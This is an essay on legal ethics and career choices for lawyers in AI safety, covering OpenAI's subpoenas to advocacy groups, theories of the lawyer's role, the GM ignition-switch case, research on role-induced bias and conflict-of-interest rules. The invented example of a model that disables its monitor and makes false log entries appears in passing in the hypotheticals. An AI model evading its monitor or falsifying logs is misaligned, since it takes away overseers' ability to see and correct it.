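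Model Rule 1.8(f) allows a donor to pay for the parents' lawyer only if the parents give informed consent, the donor doesn't interfere with the lawyer's judgement, and the lawyer keeps the parents' information confidential. Rule 5.4(c) also forbids the lawyer from letting the donor direct that judgement. A donor who funded the case hoping for a landmark ruling would have no right to block the settlement.

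These rules matter less when the lawyer's client is the advocacy group itself. Nathan Calvin's client is Encode, whose leaders can take a political risk that no lawyer should impose on a grieving family. A lawyer who cares more about changing the law than about winning compensation will face fewer conflicts of loyalty in a job like Calvin's than at a firm that represents injured people.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

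In August 2025, legislators were still debating SB 53, and OpenAI was fighting Elon Musk's lawsuit, in which Encode had filed its amicus brief. That month, OpenAI's lawyers served one subpoena on Encode and another on Calvin personally, as Krietzberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's as he and his wife sat down to dinner.

The subpoenas sought documents about any role Musk had in founding Encode, and any communications with Musk or Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, whom Musk had reportedly tried to bring into a bid for OpenAI. Zvi reports in *OpenAI #15* that Calvin answered that there were none. According to Calvin's account in *OpenAI allegedly sent police to an AI regulation advocate’s door*, the requests also covered private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Calvin believed that OpenAI was using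 Musk's lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

OpenAI sent a similar subpoena to The Midas Project, asking for all its communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said that if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded the group, the answer would have been "man I wish".

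Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer and former general counsel, defended the subpoenas in October. He wrote that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with third parties who had "a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI", according to Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025). He called subpoenas a normal way to gather information in a lawsuit and said sheriffs routinely deliver them. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only submitted comments on making the bill consistent with other standards.

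OpenAI had a fair reason to ask Encode, a small nonprofit, about Musk, since secret funding from him might have affected how the judge saw Encode's brief supporting him. That reason doesn't explain why OpenAI also requested every message between Encode and the legislators working on a safety bill.

### Four views of the lawyer's role

Scholars of legal ethics disagree about whether a lawyer should help with a lawful request like this one if the lawyer thinks it is wrong. In a 1986 article, Stephen Pepper defended lawyers who stay neutral and help. He argued that the law gives people ways to pursue their own plans, such as making contracts, founding companies and suing, but that most people can't use them without a lawyer. If lawyers refused to help with anything they disapproved of, people's legal options would depend on lawyers' morals rather than on legislation that voters can change. Pepper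 concluded that a lawyer does something morally good by helping a client do what the law allows, even if the client's choice is bad. Warner (2021), in *The Role of Attorney Conscience*, defends a similar view and calls such lawyers "amoral technicians".

On Pepper's view, OpenAI's lawyer should have explained the available requests and sent the ones OpenAI chose, provided they were lawful. The lawyer could still have tried to change OpenAI's mind, since Pepper encouraged lawyers to discuss morality with their clients. The principle also protects safety groups, which need lawyers who will defend them whatever those lawyers think of AI risk. But the principle is more convincing when the client might not find another lawyer. OpenAI could have found one within a day, so one lawyer's refusal would hardly have limited its access to the law.

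David Luban replied that being free to do something doesn't make it right and nobody has to help with every lawful act. In *Lawyers and Justice* (1988), he argued that a lawyer's role can't excuse serious harm to others unless the system that created the role justifies that particular conduct. He accepted fierce partisanship in criminal defence, where one person faces the power of the state, but here a very large company was demanding the private messages of a three-person nonprofit. Luban's argument would support a lawyer who refused to ask for messages with legislators because the request might deter people from taking part in politics.

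The difficulty with Luban's argument is that lawyers' consciences differ. If a lawyer who supports SB 53 may go easy on Encode, one who thinks the bill will give China control of the future may feel entitled to be harsher. A safety-minded lawyer who likes the argument should ask whether they would accept it from an opponent.

William Simon would also give lawyers discretion, but he ties it more closely to the law. In *The Practice of Justice* (1998) he argued that lawyers should do what seems likely to promote justice in each case, judging by the legal merits and the purposes of the relevant rules. Courts allow subpoenas so parties can find evidence. Questions about Musk's funding serve that purpose, but questions about Encode's messages with college students probably don't.

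Simon (2016), in *Duties to Organizational Clients*, also criticises lawyers for confusing the organisation they represent with its senior managers. OpenAI's nonprofit still controlled the business in August 2025, so a lawyer could reasonably have asked whether pursuing a safety group served the charitable mission or only satisfied irritated executives. But a board can decide that defending the company against Musk serves the mission, and a lawyer can't overrule that decision by reading the charter differently.

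Bradley Wendel's *Lawyers and Fidelity to Law* (2010) gives lawyers less room to act on their own views of justice. Wendel argues that people in a democracy disagree deeply about what is right, and use law to settle those disagreements well enough to live together. A lawyer should therefore respect the settlement instead of reopening it for each client. For the same reason, a lawyer should protect a client's legal entitlements, which may be less than the client wants, but shouldn't twist the law to get more.

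Wendel's approach is the most useful of the four for the OpenAI lawyer, because court rules define fairly well what the client is entitled to. In federal court, a subpoena may seek evidence that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case. The lawyers responsible for it must take reasonable steps to avoid unduly burdening the recipient. OpenAI could therefore ask about Musk, but to request messages about SB 53 it would need an honest explanation of how they related to the lawsuit. The answer should be the same whether the lawyer supports or opposes SB 53.

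Wendel offers less help when the law is weak. Suppose a model passes every test in a vague safety framework, but counsel still believes releasing it is dangerous. Fidelity to law gives counsel no reason to refuse to help, since legislators chose not to set a stricter standard. Luban's approach does give counsel a reason, which may be why it appeals to people who think the law is far behind the technology.

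### What a lawyer on the case could have done

A safety-minded lawyer on the case could have started by calling or writing to Encode to ask whether it had received money or instructions from Musk or Meta. If OpenAI wanted something more formal, the lawyer could have drafted a subpoena limited to documents showing any such funding or coordination. Encode could have responded quickly, and OpenAI would have learned what it said it wanted to know.

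The lawyer also had good arguments for leaving the messages with legislators out of the subpoena. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), a federal appeals court protected a political campaign's private internal messages from an opponent's demand for documents because disclosure would discourage people from organising. Encode could have relied on that ruling to protect some of its messages. The lawyer could have warned OpenAI that it might lose a fight over them and look like a bully. This is ordinary candid advice, and it would have served OpenAI well, since the subpoenas caused a public row within days of the bill becoming law.

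If OpenAI had insisted, the lawyer's right response would have depended on the company's reasons. Model Rule 4.4 forbids tactics with "no substantial purpose other than to embarrass, delay, or burden" someone outside the case. A lawyer who signs a document request in federal court also certifies that it has no improper purpose, such as harassment. A lawyer who believed that OpenAI meant to intimidate Encode would have had to refuse to sign. A lawyer who only thought the request unwise could have drafted it, asked for a different assignment or resigned.

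The lawyer could not have warned Calvin or told the press what had happened inside the company. When the dispute became public, Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, posted that the subpoenas didn't seem great and that saying so might put his career at risk. Achiam wasn't one of OpenAI's lawyers, but a lawyer who had worked on the subpoenas and written the same post could have lost their licence as well as their job.

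## Whether company lawyers change what companies decide

A lawyer's candid advice makes a company safer only if executives act on it. For that to happen, the lawyer must learn of a decision before it is final, have some power to delay it, and have access to someone who can overrule the managers who want to go ahead. Research on other industries suggests that many in-house lawyers lack at least one of these, and that lawyers with influence don't always use it to make companies more careful.

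### How in-house lawyers describe their own influence

*Cops, Counsel, and Entrepreneurs* gives the most detailed account, but its interviews with 42 lawyers at 22 large American companies date from the mid-1990s. Nelson and Nielsen classed 17% of the lawyers as "cops", who gave only legal advice, policed compliance and were prepared to say no. Another 33% were "entrepreneurs", who joined in business decisions and promoted the legal department as helping profits. The other half were "counsel", who mostly gave legal advice but added some business or ethical advice. This group also included anyone who didn't clearly fit elsewhere.

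Lawyers who often said no risked being told less. Some executives took their questions to the most lenient colleague, and one lawyer had to "hunt down and chase and spy on" executives to keep them in line. Lawyers who worked inside a business unit heard about problems earlier but faced more pressure from colleagues there to agree. A developer's lawyer who works alongside the research team could expect the same trade-off.

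Ten of the 11 lawyers in top management said they made the final decision on whether the company would take a legal risk, compared with 35% of the rest. Almost every lawyer could imagine going over a manager's head to stop a deal, but few could remember doing it. Perhaps executives usually listened, or perhaps the lawyers seldom tried to stop deals. Thirteen of the 42 lawyers admitted that their efforts to win executives over affected the advice they gave.

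The lawyers were describing themselves, and the sample was only partly random, so the findings can't show that a company with more lawyers who act as cops breaks fewer laws. But they suggest that a new recruit's influence will depend heavily on the general counsel, the head of the legal department.

### Powerful lawyers and lawful risks

Some of the best evidence that a company lawyer's veto works comes from share trading. Jagolinzer, Larcker and Taylor (2011), in *Corporate Governance and the Information Content of Insider Trades*, studied executives and directors who traded their own company's shares. They made substantially smaller profits when the company required the general counsel to approve each trade, which suggests that they were exploiting less private information.

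Putting lawyers in top management seems to help too. In *Executive Lawyers* (2016), Adair Morse, Wei Wang and Serena Wu compared listed companies that hired a lawyer into top management with companies that didn't. Compliance breaches fell by about half after the hire, and failures of internal monitoring by about a third. Access to the board may also matter. ACC Docket's *How Combining the Roles of Corporate Secretary and Chief Legal Officer Impacts* summarises a study of nearly 1,500 companies from 2003 to 2019, which found that companies were less likely to face regulatory violations if their top lawyer was also the corporate secretary, the officer who organises the board's meetings and records.

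But a company can take more risks without breaking any rules. *Corporate General Counsel and Financial Reporting Quality* (Hopkins, Maydew and Venkatachalam, 2015) compared companies whose general counsel was among the five best-paid executives with other companies. The first group had more aggressive accounting and lower-quality financial reports, but its highly paid lawyers also helped keep it within accounting rules. The paper concluded that these lawyers tolerated moderately aggressive behaviour but not violations of securities law.

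A newer study has similar findings. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *The Role of General Counsels in the Implementation of Changes in Accounting Estimates*, analysed 84,638 sets of quarterly results from 2006 to 2022. Companies have to estimate things like how long their equipment will last, and they may revise these estimates. When profits were about to fall just short of analysts' forecasts, companies with a highly paid general counsel were more likely to revise an estimate in a way that raised profits. The effect was weaker at companies with a strong culture of integrity or closer outside scrutiny, and it came from general counsel who were neither directors nor corporate secretaries. But a study described by Maryland Smith Research (2022) found that companies with an influential general counsel chose more cautious accounting and revealed bad news sooner.

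None of these studies was an experiment. Morse, Wang and Wu come closest to showing cause, because they track what changed after a lawyer's arrival. But a company that promotes a lawyer may also be tightening its controls in other ways, perhaps after a scandal. Yu and colleagues still found their effect after allowing for lasting differences between companies, but other changes made around the time of an appointment could still explain it. The studies of trading approval, pay and corporate secretaries show only correlations.

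If AI developers follow the same pattern, a powerful general counsel would make a breach of SB 53 less likely, but might also help the company use all the discretion the Act allows in writing its framework. A candidate should therefore consider the general counsel's goals as well as power.

### General Motors' ignition switch

In February 2014 General Motors (GM) began recalling 2.6 million cars, mostly small models such as the Chevrolet Cobalt, because a weak ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was moving. This shut off the engine and kept the airbags from inflating in a crash. A compensation fund attributed 124 deaths to the switch. GM's board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the company had taken more than a decade to begin the recall.

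Valukas (2014) told the Senate in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* that engineers knew about the stalling from the start. They treated it as an inconvenience because they didn't realise it also disabled the airbags. In 2006 the engineer who had approved the switch authorised a stronger one without changing the part number, which confused investigators for years.

GM's lawyers had several chances to notice the danger, according to Kim's *Inside Lawyers* (2016), which draws on Valukas's report. By 2005 they knew from press coverage that Cobalts stalled. In 2007 the legal department received a Wisconsin police report that correctly linked the ignition switch to an airbag failure in a fatal crash, though none of the lawyers or engineers on Cobalt cases recalled knowing about it before 2014. By 2010 the lawyers knew that airbags had failed in several fatal crashes. Outside counsel warned them that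 a jury might consider GM's inaction "egregious conduct" and award punitive damages.

GM's lawyers settled claims and left the recall to the engineers. In 2012 a newly hired lawyer asked why GM hadn't recalled the cars, and learned that colleagues had resigned themselves to the engineers' slow pace. According to Cooley's *DealBook Column Addresses Role of Counsel*, the new lawyer concluded, "We raise it with engineering and they decide." In 2013 an expert working for a claimant's lawyer took some switches apart and found that GM had changed the design. GM took another ten months to start the recall.

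Kim writes that GM had instructed its lawyers in writing since 2003 to take serious unresolved problems, including safety problems, to the general counsel. But nobody told the general counsel, Michael Millikin, about a possible recall until December 2013. Lawyers below Millikin could also settle claims of less than $5 million without his approval, so the department could handle a claim over a fatal crash without his knowing about it. ABA Journal's *GM cites 'pattern of incompetence,' fires 15 including legal execs* reports that GM dismissed 15 employees after the investigation, and Kim counts four lawyers among them.

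*A Failure to Start*, an article in ACC Docket, a magazine for in-house lawyers, defends GM's legal department on several points. It argues that the pattern was hard to spot among the many claims a carmaker receives, even if it looks obvious in hindsight, and that GM's lawyers disagreed about whether spotting such patterns was part of their job. The written policy seemed to concern breaches of law, not safety. Lawyers who had reported a problem to one of GM's many committees might reasonably have thought they had done their duty, and senior lawyers were busy with a bankruptcy.

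This defence is fair for the early years but much weaker after 2010, because outside counsel had by then explained the problem in terms any lawyer could understand. The lawyers could have taken what they knew to the general counsel, but they acted as if the decision belonged entirely to the engineers. Lawyers at an AI developer could make the same mistake if they sent every worrying incident back to the safety team and never asked what the team did about it.

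Kim would have a committee of independent directors oversee the legal department, so that its lawyers depended less on the executives they advise. Lawrence Hamermesh, another law professor, objects that executives would then confide less in the general counsel. Kim calls this speculative and thinks lawyers' greater willingness to stop serious wrongdoing would outweigh any loss. Nelson and Nielsen's interviews partly support Hamermesh, since executives did avoid stricter lawyers. But GM's lawyers had plenty of information and did little with it, so better access to information alone would not have prevented the delay.

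### When judges accept a company's own procedures

The sociologist Lauren Edelman doubted that compliance work changes companies as much as it appears to. In *Working Law* (2016), she described how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work but didn't specify how employers should comply. On the advice of lawyers and personnel managers, companies adopted anti-discrimination policies, training and complaint procedures. As these became standard, judges began to treat them as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman called this "legal endogeneity", meaning that the companies regulated by a law help to decide what it requires.

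Edelman and four colleagues tested the idea in *When Organizations Rule* (2011) on 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Judges became more likely over time to accept such procedures without examining them closely. In two 1998 harassment cases, the Supreme Court gave employers a defence that depends partly on these procedures. In some circumstances, an employer can avoid liability by showing that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and that the employee unreasonably failed to use its complaints process.

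Safety frameworks could follow the same course. If a model contributed to a disaster and the victims sued for negligence, the developer would argue that it had followed its published framework. A judge or jury with little technical knowledge might accept this as proof of reasonable care. The lawyer who wrote the framework would then have protected the company, even if it had made no one safer.

However, some procedures change conduct. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly studied 708 American workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Diversity training did little to increase the share of women and Black men in management. Making particular staff or committees responsible for progress led to much broader gains and made the other programmes work better.

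Outside pressure also helps. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, examined industrial sites covered by the US Clean Air Act. Companies that had promised to police themselves were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them closely. Both studies are observational, but they suggest which details an in-house lawyer should push for. A framework that names the person who must stop a release, and lets outsiders check compliance, is more likely to affect the release than one that describes a process without making anyone responsible for it.

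### The thin evidence on AI developers

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from ever criticising the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kelsey Piper revealed the practice in Vox that May. Sam Altman apologised, saying he hadn't known about the threat to equity and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Piper then reported that Jason Kwon, the former general counsel, had signed a letter containing the threat.

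OpenAI dropped the threat and released most former employees from their promise not to criticise it. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements had also discouraged staff from reporting problems to regulators. Someone in the legal department may have objected to the agreements privately, but OpenAI abandoned them only when a journalist was about to expose them or already had.

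Another episode shows how much weight a lawyer's approval can carry. *The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, describes a dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023. Altman reportedly told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said the model didn't need to go before the company's safety board. Murati checked with Kwon, who was confused about where Altman had got that impression. A lawyer who advises on a release would be wise to send written advice to everyone who will rely on it.

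The evidence from Anthropic is more encouraging but much weaker. In August 2026 the company promoted Elena Leichty, its associate general counsel since 2023, to general counsel, according to Legal Business' *Anthropic names new general counsel as current GC steps into policy role*. After three years there, she probably knows which teams to ask and when. But the promotion doesn't show that her advice ever changed a release. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Taps New General Counsel Amid AI Firm's Funding Push* (2025) reported that the previous general counsel, Jeffrey Bleich, answered to a chief legal officer. If that arrangement continues, the general counsel is not the company's most senior lawyer.

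There is no publicly documented case since the start of 2025 in which a lawyer's advice delayed, changed or eased the release of a frontier model. A board committee requested the two delays that Zico Kolter mentioned at the Musk trial. In the nearest example, Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved internal guidelines that allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta removed those passages after Reuters asked about them, and said they had been a mistake.

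Confidentiality explains much of this silence. If counsel persuaded a developer to wait a month and fix a dangerous model, counsel could not tell outsiders, and the company would have little desire to publicize how close it came to releasing the model. The conversation would usually be just as secret if executives ignored the advice or counsel helped them justify the release. Failures are somewhat more likely to come out eventually, because disasters get investigated, as happened at GM. The lack of known successes is therefore weak evidence that in-house lawyers have no influence, but the possibility of undisclosed successes is not a good reason to take an in-house job.

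### What a candidate can check

An applicant can learn a lot without asking to see privileged advice. They should first ask whether the general counsel reports directly to the chief executive and regularly meets independent directors without other executives present. For a more junior job, it matters whether the lawyer's manager is another lawyer or a product head whose bonus depends on the launch.

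To learn what access the legal team has to release decisions, an applicant could ask the interviewer to go through the company's most recent major release week by week, including when the legal team first saw the test results, whether the release could have gone ahead without its approval, and who would have decided if counsel and the head of product had disagreed. An interviewer who can answer only in general terms may be protecting confidential information, or the company's lawyers may see little beyond the release announcement.

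Past objections are harder to ask about because the company can't reveal what its lawyers advised. But it can usually say whether the legal or safety team has ever delayed a launch and whether the people who objected still work there. Former employees may be franker, within the limits of their own confidentiality duties. The applicant can also compare successive versions of the company's safety framework. If precise promises have repeatedly become vague just before a release, a new lawyer can expect to be asked to help weaken the next version.

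Given what Hopkins and colleagues found and the conflict of interest that shares can create, the applicant could also ask how much of the pay could come in cash. The applicant should ask to see the standard separation agreement before signing the employment contract, when it is still easy to turn the job down.

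## Whether taking a side changes what a lawyer believes

A lawyer who questions a developer carefully before joining may still see the risks differently after a few years there. Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted warned against company jobs for this reason, fearing that colleagues would change a new employee's mind through social influence rather than good arguments. 80,000 Hours thinks a complete reversal of views is unlikely, because the leading companies seem at least somewhat concerned about the risks.

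Comparing the opinions of company lawyers and advocates can't show whether taking a side changes what lawyers believe, since they choose their side partly because of what they already believe. Researchers avoid this problem by assigning sides at random. If two similar groups then disagree, the assignment probably caused the disagreement.

### Moot courts, debates and a motorcycle accident

*Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?* (Eigen and Listokin, 2012) surveyed students who argued practice appeals in moot court competitions at four American law schools over two years. The students overwhelmingly thought the legal merits favoured their assigned side. The most overconfident students also tended to be weaker advocates.

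Those students had typically spent more than 30 hours on the case, but the effect can appear much faster. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020), 391 law students argued an insider-trading case in class and then predicted the winner. Most had learned their side no more than 40 minutes earlier. Half of those who represented the government predicted that it would win, compared with a fifth of those who represented the defendant. The gap was about the same among students who had known their side for five days.

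*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) studied 473 debaters at four international competitions, which assign sides at random and allow 15 minutes to prepare. Just before each debate, the debaters estimated the probability that factual claims were true. One claim was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought Europe's passport-free travel area did their country more harm than good. On average, debaters rated a claim about 7 percentage points more likely if it helped their side than if it helped their opponents. They were also about 6 points more confident that their side would win the same debate in other rooms. Their donations to related charities barely changed before the debate.

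These effects were only about a fifth of the average in comparable laboratory experiments, so a new job is unlikely to change all of a lawyer's opinions. A shift of a few points matters most when a decision is already close, such as whether a false log entry counts as deception under SB 53. Most of the shift in factual beliefs remained the next day.

The best-known bargaining experiment is *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer. Its 94 participants read 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. They guessed what a judge had awarded, said what settlement would be fair, and then had 30 minutes to settle (Autor, 2006, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*). Some learned which side they were on before reading the testimony, and others only afterwards.

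Schwardmann and colleagues calculated that learning their side before reading the evidence widened the gap between opponents' guesses by about $25,000, in a case where the judge awarded $30,560. About 28% of the pairs who learned their sides first failed to settle, compared with 6% of the other pairs. A 2019 replication found effects about half as large. The order matters because people who know their side read the evidence looking for support for their case.

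### Which remedies worked

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (*Creating Convergence*, 1997) used the motorcycle case again, but asked half the participants to list the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating. Stark and Milyavsky (*Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, 2019) tried a similar exercise with law students acting as the parties' lawyers. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues (*Insightful or Wishful*, 2010) tested the idea on practising lawyers with real cases.

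| Remedy | Who tried it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reminding people to answer as neutral observers | Spamann, with law students | No detectable effect |
| Telling people about the bias | Babcock and colleagues, in earlier research | No effect; people expected their opponents to be biased but not themselves |
| A prize for accuracy ten times as large | Schwardmann and colleagues, with debaters | No clear effect |
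| Listing the weaknesses of one's own case | Babcock and colleagues, with 98 business students | The gap in predicted awards fell from $21,783 to $4,676, and failed settlements from 35% to 4% |
| The same | Stark and Milyavsky, with 468 law students | No significant gap in predicted awards, but a gap of about $16,000 in what each side thought fair |
| The same | Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues, with practising lawyers | No improvement |

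The law students' results are the most relevant to AI. In-house counsel who list the weaknesses of a decision not to report an incident may predict more accurately what a judge would say about it. The exercise is less likely to change their view of how much danger is acceptable, a question SB 53 largely leaves to the company. It also failed with practising lawyers, which is another reason for caution. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues suggested that lawyers resist it because they have more invested in real cases.

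### Prosecutors and advocates are affected too

None of these experiments involved a company's legal department. In Spamann's study, one of the two biased groups represented the United States government. Engel and Glockner (2014), in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, found a similar bias in people assigned to act for the prosecution or the defence, and offering €100 for an accurate prediction did not reduce it. Schwardmann and colleagues compared debaters with adjudicators, who had no side to defend, and found that both teams' beliefs had moved away from the adjudicators' by similar amounts.

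Real negotiators seem to do the same. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes a study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. When asked to identify comparable school districts, each side tended to choose those whose salaries supported its position. Lawyers working on AI have plenty of opportunities to choose comparisons this way. A developer's counsel might compare the company's safety framework with a careless competitor's, while an advocate might compare it with the rules for nuclear power stations.

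Practising lawyers are often too optimistic as well. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues asked 481 American lawyers for their minimum goal in a case heading for trial. According to ABA Journal's *Lawyers--Especially Men--May Be Too Optimistic About Case Outcomes, Survey Says*, 44% got less, and the more confident lawyers were more likely to fall short. These lawyers had chosen their own work, so the survey can't show that taking a side caused their optimism.

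The experiments therefore give no reason to choose government or advocacy over a company. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, OpenAI called the wording ambiguous, while Encode's general counsel found it clear. Either could have been right, but each reading is the one a lawyer on that side would be inclined to reach.

### Where the three jobs differ

Equity is the clearest difference. A developer's counsel often owns shares in the company, while government lawyers usually do not. Schwardmann and colleagues cite two studies that suggest ownership and pay can change beliefs. In one, squatters who received legal title to their land through a quasi-random process came to favour free markets more. In the other, a laboratory experiment with 99 people, advisers who earned a commission for recommending an investment became about 17 percentage points more likely to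 choose it themselves.

Some advocates have financial reasons to believe that AI is dangerous. A claimants' lawyer who works for a share of the damages earns more if the developer turns out to be at fault. A nonprofit lawyer who concludes that the risks are small may have to find another job. However, neither is likely to gain as much from a mistaken belief as a company lawyer whose shares multiply in value.

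In all three jobs, colleagues affect what a lawyer believes. 80,000 Hours points out that a developer's staff already believe in its decisions, so a newcomer who relies on them gets a biased picture. The same is true of a campaign group, and a group of three people may contain less disagreement than a company with a thousand. A state office that also handles fraud and privacy may have the widest mix of opinions about AI.

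The experiments lasted between an hour and several weeks, so they can't show how four years in a job affects a lawyer's beliefs. In that time a lawyer may gain promotions, friends and a larger mortgage. 80,000 Hours says that developers' pay often rewards employees for staying, and that some people stay after they think they should leave. A career prosecutor may stay far longer than most company lawyers, but with less money at stake.

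In-house lawyers have the best access to facts that could prove them wrong, because they can ask for the original test results. Advocates mostly hear about failures, since a developer has little reason to tell them about a test that went well and they might not believe it. But opponents publicly attack the mistakes of advocates and enforcement lawyers, while in-house lawyers' mistakes may stay secret, so the same amount of bias can do more damage inside a developer.

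### How law students come to separate work from values

A lawyer's attitude to work can change even if their beliefs about the facts don't. In *Divided Selves* (2017) and *From Idealists to Hired Guns?* (2018), John Bliss studied law students who had hoped to work in the public interest but moved towards jobs at large corporate firms. Bliss interviewed students and had them draw maps of their identities, showing where being a lawyer fitted in. Students bound for large firms tended to place it at a distance from what they cared about most, while those heading for public-interest work tended to place it near the centre.

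Bliss calls this "role distancing". The students stopped expecting their work to express their values but, unlike the debaters, didn't necessarily come to believe in their future clients. Bliss did not assign the students to careers, so debt, ambition and early recruitment by large firms could all have contributed to this change.

A developer's lawyer could likewise still believe that a release is dangerous but come to see the decision as somebody else's job. GM's lawyers treated the ignition switch in much the same way. The opposite change is also possible at a company with a strong public mission, where someone who joined to make AI safe may find it painful to admit that the company is making it more dangerous.

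### When an insider has simply learned something

Company lawyers who become less worried may have good reasons. They might discover that their company's monitoring works better than outsiders think, or that a frightening published result came from an unrealistic test. 80,000 Hours accepts that colleagues' good arguments may improve a newcomer's beliefs.

One way to tell whether evidence is changing a lawyer's opinions is to see whether those opinions move in both directions. Suppose a lawyer puts the chance of a serious incident in the next two years at 20%. The lawyer can't reasonably expect a year of seeing the evidence to lower that estimate to 10%, because anyone who expects to be reassured should already be less worried. The evidence might lower the estimate or raise it. If every discovery over several years favours the employer, the lawyer should suspect that something other than evidence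 is influencing the estimate. This pattern isn't proof, since outsiders may all share a mistake that inside information corrects.

The lawyer should also be able to name the fact that changed their mind. A sceptical colleague can check "The new monitor caught 58 of 60 attempts", whereas "I've met the people and they're very thoughtful" is a much weaker reason. Ideally, someone with the same access but no stake in the answer would also look at the evidence, as the adjudicators did in the debating study. Confidentiality will usually limit this test to people inside the company or outside experts it has hired.

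Stark and Milyavsky's results suggest another warning sign: a lawyer comes to think more danger is acceptable, though their estimate of the danger hasn't changed. New facts about the model are unlikely to explain that shift.

### Safeguards

The first safeguard is for lawyers to write down, before accepting the job, what would make them resign. No experiment has tested this on lawyers. The bargaining study offers indirect support, because people who judged the evidence before learning their side were less biased. Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran (2006) reviewed 94 tests of "if-then" plans, in which people decide in advance what they will do if a particular situation arises. The plans had a medium-to-large effect on whether people achieved their goals, but those goals were mostly much easier than giving up a well-paid job.

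The conditions for leaving have to be specific enough that the lawyer can't explain them away later. A lawyer at a developer might write "I'll leave if executives release a model after the safety committee has voted against it, or if they tell me to remove a material fact from an incident report" rather than "I'll leave if the company becomes irresponsible." The lawyer could give a copy to a friend and agree to discuss it every six months, without revealing confidential information. An enforcement lawyer or advocate could write a similar list, which might include being told to accuse a developer of something the evidence doesn't support.

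80,000 Hours recommends keeping friends outside the company, so that the lawyer doesn't speak only to people whose incomes depend on its success. This advice hasn't been tested, and the debating study suggests that hearing the other side isn't enough by itself. After an hour of debate, the debaters could name more arguments against their position, but the gaps in their factual beliefs and confidence had not clearly narrowed. Differences linked to their own political views did shrink, perhaps because many of them had been arguing against those views. Friends may therefore help most when the lawyer doesn't have to defend the employer to them.

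An ally at work may help too. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people judged the lengths of lines after hearing a group of actors give the same wrong answer. When one other person gave the right answer, people went along with the group only about a quarter as often. A lawyer could look for a colleague, perhaps on the safety team, who will disagree openly in meetings.

Limiting equity would reduce one source of pressure and make it easier to leave. The lawyer could ask for more of the pay in cash, sell shares whenever the company allows it, and avoid taking on expenses that depend on the share price. The evidence from the squatters and the advisers makes this sensible, although nobody has tested whether selling shares changes a company lawyer's advice. Limiting equity can't remove the whole bias, because the moot-court students owned no shares in their clients and still came to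 believe in their cases.

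## Which moves between the three sides the conflict rules allow

A lawyer who worries about absorbing one employer's view of AI risk could change sides every few years. 80,000 Hours thinks experience in government or at a frontier developer helps people get jobs in advocacy, and New York's DIGIT office recruited its deputy director from an AI security company. Conflict rules rarely forbid such a move, but they do forbid particular work in the new job, sometimes for a year or two and sometimes for life.

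Carol Tierney is an invented New York lawyer, and Halden and Corso are invented developers. At Halden, Tierney drafts the safety framework and reports an incident in which a model disabled its monitor. She then joins DIGIT, moves to a small advocacy group two years later, and finally takes a job at Corso.

### From a developer to DIGIT

Halden's standard contract bans departing staff from working for a regulator or competitor for a year. That ban almost certainly doesn't bind Tierney as a lawyer. Model Rule 5.6 forbids lawyers to make employment agreements that restrict a lawyer's right to practise after leaving, except in return for retirement benefits. The rule protects clients' freedom to choose their lawyer, and ethics opinions apply it to in-house counsel too. It less clearly invalidates a promise never to criticise the company, like the one OpenAI used to demand, and such a promise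 could be a bigger problem for a future advocate.

Halden is Tierney's former client, so under Rule 1.9 she can't act against it in the same matter or a "substantially related" one unless it consents in writing. The New York State Bar Association's *New York Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026) explains that two matters are substantially related if they involve the same transaction or dispute, or if there is a substantial risk that confidential facts a lawyer would normally have learned in the first would materially help the new client in the second. For example, a lawyer who obtained environmental permits for a shopping centre can't represent neighbours who oppose its rezoning on environmental grounds, but could defend one of the centre's tenants against eviction for unpaid rent.

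Suppose Halden reports a second monitoring failure after Tierney has joined DIGIT. General knowledge of a company's policies and practices ordinarily doesn't disqualify a lawyer, so knowing that Halden's managers dislike putting things in writing wouldn't disqualify her. But if she knows that the monitor misses a particular kind of false log entry, she has to stay off the case. Halden could object without revealing its secrets by pointing to the kind of work she did there. The bar association's commentary says that information can become obsolete, which may help AI lawyers more than most. Halden, for example, will probably have replaced both the model and the monitor within three years.

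New York is stricter about the original incident. Its Rule 1.11 bars government lawyers from matters they worked on "personally and substantially" in an earlier job, unless nobody else can legally act in their place, so DIGIT's consent would not be enough. The State Bar of California's *Chapter 1. Lawyer-Client Relationship* allows a government lawyer to work on such a matter if both the agency and the former client consent in writing.

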